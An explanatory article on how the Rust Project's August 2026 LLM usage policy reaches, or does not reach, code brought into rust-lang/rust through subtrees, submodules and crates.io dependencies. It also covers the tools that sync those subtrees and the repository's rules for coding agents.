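# How Rust's LLM policy applies to submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies

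## How the Rust repository takes in code from other projects

Rust is a programming language developed by the Rust Project, many of whose members are volunteers. They keep the compiler and standard library in one public GitHub repository, rust-lang/rust. In August 2026, five of the project's teams adopted a policy on how contributors to that repository may use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that write text and code. Nelson (2026) announced it in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* as a rule for that repository alone. Under the policy itself, the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies can have their own rules.

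Submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies are the three ways code from other repositories gets into rust-lang/rust. Much of what a Rust programmer installs comes in this way, including the package manager, the code formatter and the part of the compiler that produces machine code. So do parts of the standard library that end up in ordinary Rust programs.

### What the main repository holds

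The Rust Project's *High-level overview of the compiler source* describes the repository's layout. The compiler, rustc, is in `compiler/` and consists of around 50 interdependent crates (a crate is a Rust package). The standard library, which supplies things like strings, collections and file access, is in `library/`, and the compiler's tests are in `tests/`. Nearly everything else is under `src/`: the build system, the documentation generator rustdoc, several books about the language, and developer tools.

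A reader browsing those directories can't easily tell which project the code belongs to. `src/tools/` holds both the program that runs the compiler's tests, which belongs to the main repository, and Clippy, which has its own repository and team. Both are there because the main repository also produces Rust's releases. Its automated systems build and distribute the components that programmers install with rustup.

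### Pull requests, reviewers and teams

Anyone who wants to change the code opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of edits that others accept or reject. The Rust Project's *PR lifecycle* describes what happens next in the main repository. A bot assigns a reviewer while continuous integration (CI), the project's automatic checking system, builds the compiler with the change and runs the test suite. The reviewer may ask for alterations or refer a substantial change to the whole responsible team. If the change could break existing programs, the reviewer can also request a "crater run", which uses the modified compiler to try to compile every crate on crates.io, Rust's public package registry.

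A reviewer approves a PR by writing the command "r+" in a comment. Bors, the merge bot, handles all merges. It puts the PR in a queue, runs the tests on every platform Rust supports and merges the change if they pass. The code then appears in the next nightly, the version of the compiler that the project publishes every day.

The right to give that command is the main form of authority over the code. According to the Rust Project's notes on the compiler team, the team often offers it to people who have already made a number of PRs. Reviewers are scarce. Nelson counted 1,281 open PRs in August 2026 and said the project has long had more people who want to write code than people willing to review it. Nelson also argued that catching bugs is the smaller part of a review and that much of the work is deciding whether a change is a good idea. If that is right, it matters a great deal which team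 reviews the code, because teams may want different things from it.

The Rust Project's *All Rust Teams* listed 124 active teams in August 2026, counting working groups and small project groups. The five teams that adopted the August policy are compiler, library, types, rustdoc and bootstrap, which looks after the build system. They work largely on code in the main repository. Cargo, Clippy, Miri, rustfmt and rust-analyzer each have a separate team, and a group of crate maintainers looks after official packages such as log and libc. Membership overlaps a good deal. Jakub Beránek, for example, is on the compiler, bootstrap and infrastructure teams and is also a crate maintainer.

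### The three routes

A **subtree** is a full copy of another repository's files inside the main repository. A contributor can edit these files in the same PR as a change to the compiler. Most of the tool's development happens in the original, called the upstream repository. Because people change both copies, maintainers have to copy edits in both directions from time to time, using a PR for each transfer.

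A **submodule** is a link in the main repository that records the address of another repository and one exact commit, meaning one saved version of its files. In the Rust Project's repository, the entry for LLVM, the toolkit that rustc uses to generate and optimise machine code, consists only of an address and a commit number. The Rust Project's *Using Git* explains that the linked project has its own history, issue tracker and PRs, and that the link stays on the same commit until somebody updates it.

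A **crates.io dependency** is even less closely tied to the main repository, which holds neither its files nor a link to its source repository. The main repository lists a package name and version, and Cargo, Rust's package manager, downloads that version from the registry. For the compiler, the Rust Project's *Third-party and Out-of-tree Crates Policy* distinguishes two kinds of package. The compiler team maintains some packages itself, in separate repositories within the rust-lang organisation on GitHub, and everyone who can approve PRs in the main repository should be able to approve them there too. The team has much less control over third-party crates, which belong to outsiders. It wants them to be well maintained and, where possible, to have a compiler team member among their maintainers.

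How does the project choose a route? The rule of thumb in the Rust Project's *Using external repositories*, a chapter of the guide for compiler developers, has three parts:

- crates.io for libraries that other Rust programmers might find useful;
- subtrees for tools that depend on the compiler's internals and need updating when those internals change;
- submodules for tools that are independent of the compiler.

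This works fairly well for tools. Miri, an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour in Rust programs, is closely tied to the compiler's internals and is a subtree, while Cargo is a submodule. But a tool can move from one category to the other. Aleksey Kladov added rust-analyzer, which code editors use to analyse Rust code, as a submodule in July 2020. The stated reason was that it did not depend on the specifics of the compiler. It is now a subtree, and *How Josh helps Rust manage code across multiple repositories* (Beránek and Jung, 2026) includes it among the tools with deep ties to the compiler.

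The rule fits libraries less well. The backtrace library, which lets a crashing program print the chain of function calls that led to the crash, is useful to anyone and is on crates.io. The standard library used to get it from there, but in July 2020 Alex Crichton switched it to a submodule. The reason given in the Rust Project's log is technical: the new version has to open files to find debugging information, so it needs the standard library's file functions, which it can use only if it is built as part of the standard library.

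### What comes in, and where it ends up

The table sorts the incoming code by destination. It lists the ten subtrees in the July 2026 text of the developer guide and the twelve submodules in the Rust Project's `.gitmodules` file, which git itself reads, as of 30 August 2026. The crates.io column has only examples. For the compiler, these are rustc-rayon, which is the guide's own example, and two packages from the Rust Project's *Repositories maintained by the Compiler Team*. The standard library examples come from Crichton's 2020 message.

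| Ends up in | Subtrees | Submodules | Crates.io dependencies (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | rustc_codegen_cranelift, rustc_codegen_gcc | llvm-project, gcc, enzyme | rustc-rayon, rustc-stable-hash, stacker |
| Standard library | compiler-builtins, portable-simd, stdarch | backtrace | object, addr2line, gimli, miniz_oxide |
| Shipped tools | clippy, miri, rustfmt, rust-analyzer | cargo | packages that the tools themselves use |
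| Documentation | rustc-dev-guide | book, reference, nomicon, rust-by-example, edition-guide, embedded-book | |
| Build process only | | rustc-perf | |

The Rust compiler, rustc, uses a code generator for the last stage of its work. This is normally LLVM, of which Rust keeps its own modified copy. The two rustc_codegen subtrees connect rustc to alternative generators, Cranelift and GCC, and the gcc submodule holds GCC's source code. Enzyme supports automatic differentiation, the calculation of derivatives of functions in a program. The only entry in the last row, rustc-perf, is a performance-testing suite that the tool for building optimised releases needs to run.

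Code in the standard library row travels furthest. A bug in rustfmt can spoil the layout of a file, whereas the standard library goes into other people's finished programs. compiler-builtins has the low-level routines that compiled code calls for operations the processor lacks, stdarch gives access to instructions specific to one kind of processor, and portable-simd offers vector arithmetic that works across many kinds. Crichton's message of 2020 has a warning on this point about object, addr2line and the other packages that came in with backtrace: adding them called for extra attention, since every Rust program would include them by default. (Crichton added that the C library they replaced was already in every program, and had a record of memory-safety problems.)

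The documentation row carries less risk. It also contains the only submodule from outside the rust-lang organisation, the book on embedded programming, which belongs to the rust-embedded organisation on GitHub.

The table lists stdarch as a subtree, but part of the guide calls it a submodule. The guide's July 2026 text includes stdarch in its list of subtrees and then, further down the same page, gives it as an example of a submodule that the standard library requires. The second statement is out of date, but it remains in a later, undated version of the Rust Project's *Using external repositories*, and *Using Git* repeats it. The Rust Project's log shows that Beránek removed the stdarch submodule on 23 June 2025, the `.gitmodules` file of August 2026 has no entry for it, and Beránek and Jung name it among the current subtrees. The August policy covers neither subtrees nor submodules, so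 the error doesn't change which rules apply. It does affect review, because when new stdarch code arrives, a reviewer in the main repository has to look at the changed files themselves rather than a new commit number.

Stdarch is part of a longer shift from linking to other projects to copying in their code. Rustfmt stopped being a submodule in May 2021, rust-analyzer in July 2022, Miri in September 2022 and the developer guide in January 2025, and all of them are now subtrees. In March 2023 Mark Rousskov moved rust-installer's code into the main repository outright, because nothing else used it and a separate upstream made changes harder to review. It has been ordinary main-repository code ever since, so the move also determined which side of the LLM policy's boundary it would fall on three years later.

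### Why the tools keep their own repositories

The project could also move everything else into the main repository, which would end the copying and linking. Beránek and Jung accept that a single repository has advantages, mainly that one PR can change the compiler and a tool together. They argue against it because the main repository is large, which can put off newcomers, and its CI is slow and complicated. A tool in its own repository has faster tests, and its team can release it separately from the rest of Rust.

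Keeping a tool in its own repository also lets its team give a new maintainer the right to merge changes to that tool alone. In the main repository, the same person would need rights over "all of Rust". Separate permissions make it easier to recruit maintainers, and they also mean that some of the people who approve changes to Miri or rust-analyzer may have no authority over the compiler that ships with them.

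Working habits are another reason, and the one that bears most directly on LLMs. The main repository's processes mostly suit the compiler team, and other teams review code and track issues differently. Whether to accept machine-written code, and what an author must tell the reviewer about it, are part of how a team reviews. The project had already let its tool teams decide such matters for themselves, and the exemption in the August policy follows that arrangement.

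The tools can't be kept completely separate either, because releases are built from the main repository and need the tools' code there. Some tools also use parts of the compiler that have no stability guarantee, so a compiler change can break them. With a submodule, developers have to merge the compiler change, fix the tool in its own repository, and then merge a second PR in the main repository to point the submodule at the fixed version. Until then, the nightly release may include a broken tool. Rust used to handle Clippy and Miri this way, and Beránek and Jung call the experience "extremely poor" for both users and developers. A subtree avoids this problem because the compiler change and the tool fix can go into the same PR.

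The Rust Project's *Contributing to Rust*, as of August 2026, requires changes to a submodule to go to that submodule's own repository. Changes to a subtree should preferably go to its upstream repository, but contributors may edit the copy in the Rust repository when the edit belongs with a compiler change. According to the developer guide, anyone whose compiler change breaks a subtree tool should fix the tool in the same PR.

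AI coding agents face stricter rules. The Rust Project's *Agent instructions*, a file in the main repository that agents read before they start work, tells them to find out who owns code before changing it, and to send the user to the owner's repository if the bug is in Cargo, Clippy, rustfmt, Miri or rust-analyzer. It bars them from editing any externally maintained source in a copy of the main repository, even for repairs that accompany a compiler change. Read literally, the instructions require an agent whose change to rustc breaks Clippy to leave the Clippy part of the PR to a person.

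## What the August 2026 policy covers and where it stops

The agent instructions are a stricter version of the rules that the Rust Project wrote for people in its August policy. In its short summary, the policy allows contributors to use LLMs to answer questions, analyse, refine, check, suggest and review, "But not to create." Much of the rest of the policy consists of exceptions to either the permitted uses or the ban on creating.

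The Rust Project describes the document as a moderation policy and accepts that many of its clauses are unenforceable. The aim is to remove plausible deniability, so that anyone who breaks a rule has to do it knowingly. Reviewers don't have to investigate whether an author used an LLM. They also shouldn't treat style as evidence, because people are most likely to suspect second-language speakers, neurodivergent writers and those who over-explain.

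### Private use and public text

The policy allows any use where only the contributor sees the output, and it doesn't require them to disclose that use. A contributor can ask an LLM to explain the codebase, summarise a long discussion or criticise a draft. They can also have it produce several solutions to a problem, learn from them, and write their own from scratch. Contributors may post LLM-created PRs solely to run tools such as crater on them, if they clearly mark the PRs as experimental. Disclosure is optional for these PRs until the contributor removes the marking.

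The rules for public prose are much stricter. The policy bans LLM-created comments, issue reports and PR descriptions posted from a personal account, as well as LLM-created documentation. Documentation here includes long source comments, safety comments that explain why unsafe code is correct, and diagnostics, which are the compiler's errors and warnings. A contributor may still quote an LLM in a comment if they mark the quotation and the comment makes sense without it.

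These bans cover text "originally created by an LLM", and text stays in that category however much it is later edited. The stated reason is that the origin sets a style that is very hard to change. The policy treats editor auto-completion the same as chat output, though most completions are expected to count as trivial.

The policy permits several uses of LLMs with disclosure, including trivial changes. A change is trivial if there is only one way to write it or the alternatives are nearly identical, as with a typo fix or a type signature that a trait requires. The policy also allows machine translation and using an LLM to find bugs, provided that a person verifies each bug. Maintainers can approve LLM review bots, but the bots need their own accounts, and their comments can't block a PR unless a human reviewer endorses them. Teams may decide that some code needs no review, but they may not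 substitute an LLM's review for a person's.

### The conditions on LLM-created code

Code gets more room than prose, as an experiment meant to inform later rules. LLM-created code is allowed, with disclosure, if it meets five conditions:

- **Pre-arranged:** a reviewer has agreed in advance to review an LLM-created PR. A new contributor must talk first to the same reviewer who will be assigned to it.
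- **Non-critical:** the change is extremely unlikely to damage soundness, the guarantee that safe Rust code can't cause undefined behaviour such as memory corruption. Internal tools such as tidy, which checks the repository's source files, are probably fine. The trait system and the query system, both central parts of the compiler, probably aren't.
- **High-quality:** it meets at least the standard for other code.
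- **Well-tested:** the tests cover every edge case that the author or reviewer can think of. If that part of the code has no test suite, the author has to write one or close the PR.
- **Well-reviewed:** author and reviewer both commit to understanding the code fully.

As of 20 August 2026, the Rust Project's pull request template has two disclosure checkboxes. One is for authors who did not use an LLM to create a change in the PR, and the other is for authors who did and have explained how. The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, an undated chapter of the compiler developers' guide, asks authors who used an LLM to describe the extent and purpose of the use, and in particular whether the LLM came up with the idea or only implemented it. Authors must write the disclosure themselves. The project doesn't mind which model they used, and the guide gives a bare "Generated with Claude Code"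 line as one example of bad disclosure.

The Rust Project's guidance allows reviewers to close an obviously LLM-created PR that has no disclosure, but doesn't require them to. Deliberately misrepresenting LLM use violates the project's Code of Conduct and leads to a warning, and repeated violations may lead to a ban. Reviewers and moderators handle other breaches at their discretion.

Two further rules are mainly meant to track and limit the experiment. LLM-created PRs get an `ai-assisted` label, and a circuit breaker pauses merging them when they exceed half of all merges in six weeks.

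### The exception for project members

Members of the rust-lang organisation don't have to meet the non-critical condition. The policy leaves the judgement to the author and reviewer, and then strongly discourages them from using this freedom, because LLMs are good at producing plausible code and soundness is hard to test. The exception removes only that one condition. A member still needs a willing reviewer, tests, a full review and a disclosure, and must still write the safety comments by hand. (PRs written before the policy took effect are also exempt from the non-critical condition.)

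Nelson's announcement says the exception is for an author who is "already a domain expert", but the policy has no test of expertise. As written, it would allow a rust-lang member who has never touched the trait system to submit LLM-created changes to it, but not an outside specialist. The policy's wording takes precedence, though the announcement is probably the better guide to how Nelson hoped people would use the exception.

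The adopted policy exempts project members from one condition and tells new contributors to expect heavier scrutiny. This is odd because Nelson, whose GitHub account is jyn514, argued against different standards for members in the PR that proposed the policy, *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026). The PR listed them among the alternatives. Nelson wrote that they would make moderation much easier and allow more experiments, but would also reinforce existing power structures and seem unfriendly to newcomers.

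Members who work with coding agents will find the exception hard to use. As of 30 August 2026, the Rust Project's agent instructions ban agents from implementing any soundness-sensitive change, with no exception for members. An agent that follows them may find or add a failing test but must then stop. The instructions also allow rules for agents to be stricter than rules for people, as long as they create no new obligations for people, so they don't strictly conflict with the policy.

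### Two conditions for the policy to apply

According to the scope section of its appendix, the policy applies only to rust-lang/rust, and within that repository only to the five teams that have ratified it and their subteams.

| | The team has ratified the policy | The team has not ratified it |
|---|---|---|
| **In rust-lang/rust** | Applies. Example: a fix to the compiler's parser | Does not apply. Example: a language-team tracking issue |
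| **In another repository** | Does not apply. Example: a package that a libs subteam maintains separately | Does not apply. Example: a change to Cargo |

If the parser fix also changes an error message, a person has to write that message. An LLM may still help with the logic if the PR meets the conditions above.

The language team, which designs the language, hasn't ratified the policy, so the ban on LLM-created issue text doesn't cover its tracking issues, which record the progress of unfinished features. The ban does cover reports of compiler bugs, which can appear on the same GitHub issue list. A contributor therefore needs to know which team an issue belongs to, and can't tell from the repository alone.

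Ratification binds the library team's subteams, but only for their work in the main repository. The August policy doesn't apply to packages that a subteam maintains in its own repository, even though the same people may review changes in both places. The same is true of the compiler team's separate packages, such as stacker.

Cargo, with its own repository and team, fails both tests.

Subtrees don't fit the table. The files of stdarch, for example, are stored in rust-lang/rust and form part of the standard library, whose team has ratified the policy. Both conditions seem to hold, but the scope section excludes subtrees by name. The policy therefore treats code as being in the main repository only if its home is there, not if the repository just holds a copy.

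### The exclusions, clause by clause

The scope section leaves three groups "free to set their own policies".

**Other repositories in rust-lang** include the upstream repositories of Clippy, Miri and the other official tools, as well as Forge, the site where the policy appears. If the people in charge of one of these repositories write no LLM rule, the August policy does not apply by default.

The clause on submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies partly overlaps with the clause before it, since most of the submodules and subtrees have upstream repositories in the rust-lang organisation. It also covers code that the previous clause doesn't: subtree files, because they are physically in rust-lang/rust, and code from outside the organisation, such as the embedded programming book or a third-party crate.

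The policy doesn't explain how to treat changes that bring in code from submodules, subtrees or dependencies. Updating a submodule's commit number or a dependency's version number requires a PR in the main repository. The natural reading is that the policy covers that PR, including the ban on LLM-created descriptions, but not the code it brings in. A PR that changes the compiler and also repairs a subtree is harder to classify. The policy plainly covers the compiler changes and not the subtree changes, but they arrive together and may have the same reviewer. The template's checkboxes refer to any change "in this PR" and make no exception for subtree files, so an author who follows the form will disclose LLM use in either part. Nothing similar extends the other conditions, such as the one on soundness, to the subtree changes.

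The policy excludes the work of teams that have not ratified it, and it names the language and edition teams. Its examples of excluded work include the language team's tracking issues, proposals and stabilisation reports, the last of which argue for making an experimental feature permanent. Language documentation and the style guide are also excluded. The language reference is excluded for this reason and because it is a submodule.

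In the policy's last examples, the name of a compiler lint (a check that warns about suspicious code) is exempt, but the warning it prints is covered. Direct quotations from excluded material are also exempt, even in documentation and diagnostics. If the language documentation contained an LLM-written sentence, a compiler error could quote it, but nobody could have an LLM write the same sentence for the error message.

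### Why subtrees are outside

jyn514 stated the exclusion in the first lines of the proposal and explained it further down. The main repository was facing a "deluge" of low-effort PRs written mostly by LLMs. Subtrees didn't have the same moderation problems, so there was no time pressure to write a rule for them.

The proposal's backers had also tried for more than a month to agree on a policy for the whole project. They made no significant progress, so they proposed a narrower one, "cutting our losses", rather than continue deciding case by case. jyn514 added that teams can have good reasons to differ, because the standard for correctness is "much higher within the compiler than within Clippy".

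The proposal excludes submodules and crates.io dependencies as well, but has no separate explanation for them. The reasons carry over unevenly.

The moderation argument also applies fairly well here. Since submodule changes go to the submodule's own repository, a flood of poor PRs to Cargo would burden Cargo's reviewers without adding to the main repository's queue. The same is true of a crate developed elsewhere. jyn514 offered no evidence on whether those reviewers face such a flood. The claim about subtrees also lacks evidence, since the proposal has no count of LLM-created PRs to Clippy or Miri to compare with the main repository's.

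The policy excludes submodules and crates that the Rust Project runs itself because the project couldn't agree on a wider rule. A project-wide rule would have covered Cargo, the reference and the compiler team's own packages, and their maintainers would have had to accept it. Even if everyone in the project had agreed, it couldn't have told the developers of third-party crates or the original LLVM and GCC projects how to write their code. It could only decide what to accept from them, for instance by refusing a new version of a package, and the alternatives jyn514 considered don't include such a rule.

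The argument from correctness is the weakest of the three. It suits Clippy, where a mistake usually means a bad warning, but not compiler-builtins, stdarch or portable-simd, three other subtrees whose code goes into finished Rust programs. If stricter standards of correctness call for stricter LLM rules, those three need rules at least as strict as the compiler's, and so do gimli, object and the other crates.io packages that the standard library uses. Even for Clippy, the difference hasn't mattered much, because its team has adopted the same policy for its own repository (Clippy's *LLM Usage*).

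The reasons all concern reviewers' time and the difficulty of getting people to agree, and have little to do with what goes into a Rust release. That makes sense for a moderation policy, and it explains why the policy's scope depends on which PR queue a change enters rather than where the code ends up. The non-critical condition fits this scope least well, because it is meant to protect users from unsound code. The August policy restricts an LLM-created change to the trait system for that reason, while an equally delicate change to stdarch is subject only to the rules of stdarch's own repository.

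jyn514 did see one practical cost in drawing the line here. With a single rule for the whole project, it would be easier to bring a separately developed tool into the main repository later. The project did exactly that with rust-installer in 2023. The August policy has no rule for LLM-created code that a tool already contains when such a move takes place.

### How five teams came to agree

Before the policy, according to Nelson, anything was acceptable in practice unless it was "obviously horrible". Moderators could cite a compiler-team policy on burdensome PRs, but enforcement was inconsistent and newcomers had no way to learn what was expected. Some newcomers were proposing risky compiler optimisations as their first contribution.

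jyn514 opened the proposal on 17 April 2026, after a discussion of more than 3,000 messages on Zulip, the project's chat system. To keep the new discussion within bounds, the proposal ruled several subjects off-topic: the social, economic and environmental effects of LLMs, moral judgements about the people who use them, and copyright. On copyright, jyn514 reported initial confirmation from US lawyers that LLM output was unlikely to cause problems under US law, with European advice still to come. A copyright problem would have been difficult to confine to one repository, because code from subtrees and dependencies reaches users in the same releases.

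The proposal also rejected three simpler options. A complete ban would probably not have won agreement and, jyn514 believed, would have driven many people out of the project. A rule allowing "responsible and appropriate" use would have left moderators arguing over what those words meant. Having no policy would have taken no work, but distrust and case-by-case disputes would have continued.

Several teams then had to approve the policy together through a final comment period, the project's formal procedure for group decisions. On 24 May another contributor, clarfonthey, tallied the votes against the recommendation that all but two members of each team should approve. The types, compiler and rustdoc teams had reached that level, rustdoc unanimously, but the library team was one approval short and a formal concern was still blocking the process. The discussion had been locked as "too heated"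 the day before, and jyn514 reopened it after RustWeek, a conference that had kept many members busy. Josh Triplett of the library team then worked with jyn514 and two others to settle the remaining concerns.

The proposal was still open on 12 June. The project merged it in the following weeks, and Nelson announced the result on 5 August.

### Amending the policy

Minor edits such as typo fixes need only an ordinary PR approval. Adding or cancelling a rule requires a major change proposal with two approvals and no outstanding concerns from each ratifying team. Any one of these teams can therefore stop such a change, even though they chose a narrow scope partly to reach agreement.

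Tyler Mandry, a member of the compiler team, objected to this procedure in June. Mandry argued that even within the compiler team, a controversial decision rarely gets through without a concern, so the requirement would create a bias towards inaction. Mandry also thought that a team must be free to withdraw on its own and that the policy should say so. clarfonthey doubted that the compiler and library teams could follow different policies, because changes to one affect the other so much. clarfonthey could imagine only the rustdoc team leaving, by moving rustdoc out of the main repository and making it a subtree. That would take rustdoc's code out of the policy's scope without any change to the policy's text.

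The Rust Project's policy text of 5 August 2026 keeps the requirement that Mandry criticised. The leadership council can change the amendment procedure if it proves unworkable, especially if it hampers a team's decisions about its own area. The ratifying teams can jointly dissolve the policy, and the council can end it on evidence of active harm, but there is no provision for a single team to withdraw. Rules from a future project-wide LLM committee would override the policy.

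One link suggests that the policy text may have changed during August. The Rust Project's agent instructions of 30 August link to a "disclosure requirements" heading on the policy page, but the 5 August text has no such heading. Either somebody added a section in between or the link is wrong. A mistaken link is quite possible, because the instructions ask authors to describe the extent and purpose of LLM use, which is almost exactly what the developer guide has under the heading "Disclosure guidelines". A new section that only restates the guide may have counted as a minor edit, but one that makes the guide's advice binding should have gone through all five teams. Anyone relying on the details of disclosure should check the current policy page.

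Disclosure is also the rule most likely to loosen. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the project's official discussion thread, a contributor with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked about using AI auto-completion to save keystrokes. Someone replied by quoting the policy, which requires disclosure even for trivial completions, but called that requirement "probably overboard". Another participant, with over 100 PRs to the repository in more than a decade, wanted a much larger change, in which the project would judge LLM-assisted work on its merits. This contributor also found it patronising to have a request for review moved to a mentoring channel. The reply asked for patience while the experiments run, with a survey of maintainers and recent contributors to follow.

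## How subtree changes cross between repositories

A contributor can change a subtree's files in either the tool's upstream repository or the main one, and that choice determines who reviews the change and which LLM rule the contributor has to follow. When a maintainer later copies the change to the other repository, it is usually a small part of a much larger PR.

### From a tool's repository to a Rust release

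Most changes start upstream. For example, a contributor who fixes a bug in Miri opens a PR in Miri's own repository, where Miri's LLM rule applies. Miri's undated *Contribution Guide* prohibits contributors from submitting LLM-generated code unless a Miri maintainer has already agreed to mentor them. A maintainer reviews the PR, usually over several rounds. The contributor puts each round of corrections in new commits, then combines them into one when the reviewer is satisfied.

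After the merge, the fix is in Miri's repository but not yet in the main Rust repository, rust-lang/rust. To sync it there, a Miri maintainer runs rustc-josh-sync, which puts Miri's latest commits on a branch in the maintainer's own copy of rust-lang/rust, and then opens a PR from that branch. If the PR conflicts with other people's edits in the main repository, the maintainer has to bring those edits into Miri and then start again.

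A sync PR looks very different from an ordinary one. *miri subtree update* (RalfJung, 2025) contained 16 commits by several people. Its description explained the reason for the sync in two sentences (a test was failing at random), gave the identifier of the latest Miri commit, and noted that josh-sync had created the update. It ended with "r? @ghost", a command that leaves a PR without a real reviewer. Bors merged it the next day.

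RalfJung is the GitHub account of Ralf Jung, a Miri maintainer who co-wrote the June article on Josh. In May 2026 Jung both opened and approved another Miri sync, according to the Rust Project's log. Clippy's maintainers have split these two steps at least once. In autumn 2026 Philipp Krones opened a Clippy sync and Manish Goregaokar, who also merges PRs in Clippy's repository, approved it (the log lists the approval under Manishearth).

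Neither practice breaks the August policy, which lets teams merge code without review. But in these cases the meaningful review happens upstream, and nobody outside the tool's team may read the new code before it ships. The main repository runs another round of tests to check that the tool works with the current compiler, although Miri's own test suite is stricter. Because the August policy excludes subtrees, the only LLM rule these commits have had to meet is Miri's.

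The code then appears in the next nightly and moves on to beta and stable. Clippy's sync instructions, as of July 2026, call for a sync every two weeks, starting on the day of a stable release. This interval avoids flooding the main repository's PR queue and gives every new feature at least two weeks in nightly before beta. Rust has a six-week release cycle, and a change spends one full cycle in beta. If the syncs run on time, a change that Clippy's team merges today will reach stable Rust in roughly eight to fourteen weeks.

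### The move from git subtree to Josh

A sync has to carry over the files' history as well as their contents, and Rust's maintainers had trouble finding a tool that could do this. They began with git subtree, whose standard version Beránek and Jung call "entirely unusable" for a repository of Rust's size. Under Clippy's instructions, maintainers replace part of their git installation with a patched version and raise a memory limit. On Debian they also edit the first line of the script. Even the patched version failed on Miri, where a sync did not finish after many hours. Beránek and Jung suspect that the cause is Miri's complicated history, since developers once moved a large piece of its code into the compiler.

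Josh, short for Just One Single History, can filter the main repository by a path such as `src/tools/miri` to produce a history that contains only Miri's files, placed at the top level. The filter is reversible, so Josh can also convert new commits from Miri's repository into commits for the main one. Rustc-josh-sync is a small program built on Josh that gives all the projects using Josh the same two commands. The `rust-version` file in each project's repository records the last main-repository commit that a sync brought in.

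An earlier sync program for the developer guide also converted the finished copy back and compared the result with the original. If the two differed, it printed a warning not to merge (the code is in the Rust Project's repository). This check detects copying errors but doesn't assess the code's quality or identify who wrote it.

Projects switched from git subtree to Josh over several years. Miri's maintainers made their first Josh sync in 2022, according to a commit message in the Rust Project's history. By June 2026, Miri, rust-analyzer, compiler-builtins, stdarch and the developer guide all used Josh, while Clippy and a few others still used git subtree. The Rust Project's instructions for rustc_codegen_gcc still had the git subtree commands in September, and a mid-October sync in Clippy's history also followed the git subtree procedure. A later automatic PR in Clippy's repository is titled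 "Rustc pull update", which matches the PRs that josh-sync opens for other projects, so Clippy probably switched between mid-October and early December.

By 5 December 2026, the Rust Project's developer guide described all subtrees as Josh subtrees and said the project "used to" use git subtree. That may be accurate, but the page still has its outdated line about stdarch, so it is weak evidence that rustc_codegen_gcc uses Josh.

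The new tool, rustc-josh-sync, also reversed the meaning of "push". Maintainers run git subtree from the main repository, so "push" sends edits out to Clippy. They run rustc-josh-sync from the subtree project's own repository, so "push" sends that project's changes into the main repository. Readers of older instructions can tell which direction is meant by checking which repository the command runs from.

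### From the main repository back to the tool

Compiler developers also change subtree files, mostly to keep the tools working when the compiler's internals change. In October 2026, for example, Adwin White renamed an internal function called `with_post_analysis_normalized`. Clippy's files had to change as well, so the renaming commit is in Clippy's history. That history also includes the merge of a PR by White that lcnr, a member of the types team, had approved.

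Here the review happens in the main repository, normally by someone who knows the compiler. The reviewer sees the compiler and Clippy changes together. The August policy applies to the compiler change. Both changes go out in the next nightly, possibly before anyone on the Clippy team has looked at the edit to Clippy's files.

The sync back upstream comes later. In mid-October Krones merged the accumulated edits into a branch of Clippy, moved Clippy to the nightly compiler of 15 October, and opened a PR in Clippy's repository. Under Clippy's instructions, the person doing the sync waits for somebody to merge the PR, and contacts the team if they want it merged faster. The PR contains a mixture of commits by compiler contributors who may never have opened one in Clippy's repository themselves. The reviewer can correct the edits but can't easily refuse them, because the main repository has already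 merged them and Clippy has to work with the new compiler.

Projects on Josh can automate most of this. The Rust Project's *josh sync* includes a ready-made workflow that opens a PR in the tool's repository or updates an existing one. The example schedule runs it every Monday and Thursday. The workflow can also post a message on Zulip if there is a merge conflict or the PR stays open for more than a week. In February 2026 a bot prepared one of these syncs for Miri. Jung then fixed a build failure and merged it, according to Miri's log.

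The message on such a merge is short. The Rust Project's *Merge ref 'b6fdaf2a1573' from rust-lang/rust*, for example, has the commit identifiers on both sides, a link to the changes and the name of the tool. To find out how somebody wrote a particular edit, a Miri maintainer has to find the original PR in the main repository.

A PR in Miri's or Clippy's repository is subject to that repository's own LLM rule. Both rules are written for people submitting their own work, which doesn't describe a bot copying other people's merged commits.

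### What coding agents may edit

The Rust Project's instructions for coding agents are in a file called `AGENTS.md` at the top of the main repository. As of 30 August 2026 they set three checks, or "gates", which an agent has to apply in order before it edits anything:

1. **Ownership:** does the code belong to another repository?
2. **Prohibited text:** would the agent have to write something that only people may write, such as documentation or an error message?
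3. **Reviewer:** has the user named another person who agreed in advance to review the change?

The ownership gate covers subtrees, submodules and everything in `src/tools`. That directory also holds programs that belong to the main repository, such as tidy, so the agent has to look up each tool's owner. When the user already knows that a bug is in an outside tool, the agent must redirect them immediately, without investigating the bug or asking who will review the fix.

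The user can't override a failed gate, even by naming a reviewer, confirming the request or promising to edit the result afterwards. The agent may not offer the same work as a draft or template. If the user separately asks, it may still read, explain and review code, and suggest solutions for the user to implement from scratch. If the agent discovers partway through a task that the change involves another project's code, it must apply the ownership gate again before its next edit.

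The instructions have one exception to the ownership rule, which lets an agent update an "integration pointer" at the user's explicit request. They don't define the term, but it fits the commit hash that a parent repository records for a submodule. A subtree has no equivalent, so the exception probably doesn't apply to subtrees.

Some tools have their own agent files. The file list in rust-analyzer's *Merge ref '4e391cf2425c' from rust-lang/rust* includes `AI_POLICY.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. Since a subtree is a full copy, these files should also be in rust-analyzer's directory in the main repository. An agent working there could find two sets of instructions, written by different teams for different repositories.

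### When a compiler change breaks a tool

The ownership gate makes sense for a Clippy bug unrelated to the compiler, because Clippy's team should review that fix in Clippy's repository. The gate works badly when a contributor's compiler change breaks Clippy's build.

According to the developer guide, the repair should go in the same PR. Miri's guide similarly advises anyone whose work involves both Miri and the compiler to edit the copy in `src/tools/miri`, and says a maintainer will eventually copy the edits back to the Miri repository. The agent instructions, however, prohibit those edits. The table compares what agents and people may do.

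| Task | Coding agent following `AGENTS.md` | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Change the compiler | Allowed with a named reviewer, unless the code is soundness-sensitive | Allowed; LLM-created code must meet the August policy's conditions |
| Work out why Clippy no longer builds | Allowed if the user asks for an explanation | Allowed, with or without an LLM's help |
| Repair Clippy's files in the main repository | Banned | Expected; the rule on using an LLM is unclear |
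| Regenerate Miri's expected test output in the main repository | Banned on a literal reading | Allowed, using the existing `--bless` option |

Many agents will never get as far as the repair. The instructions class type checking, normalisation and the construction of the compiler's intermediate code as soundness-sensitive, even when a patch is small. Internal changes in these areas are also likely to break Clippy or Miri. White's renaming involved normalisation, so an agent would probably have had to leave even that to a person.

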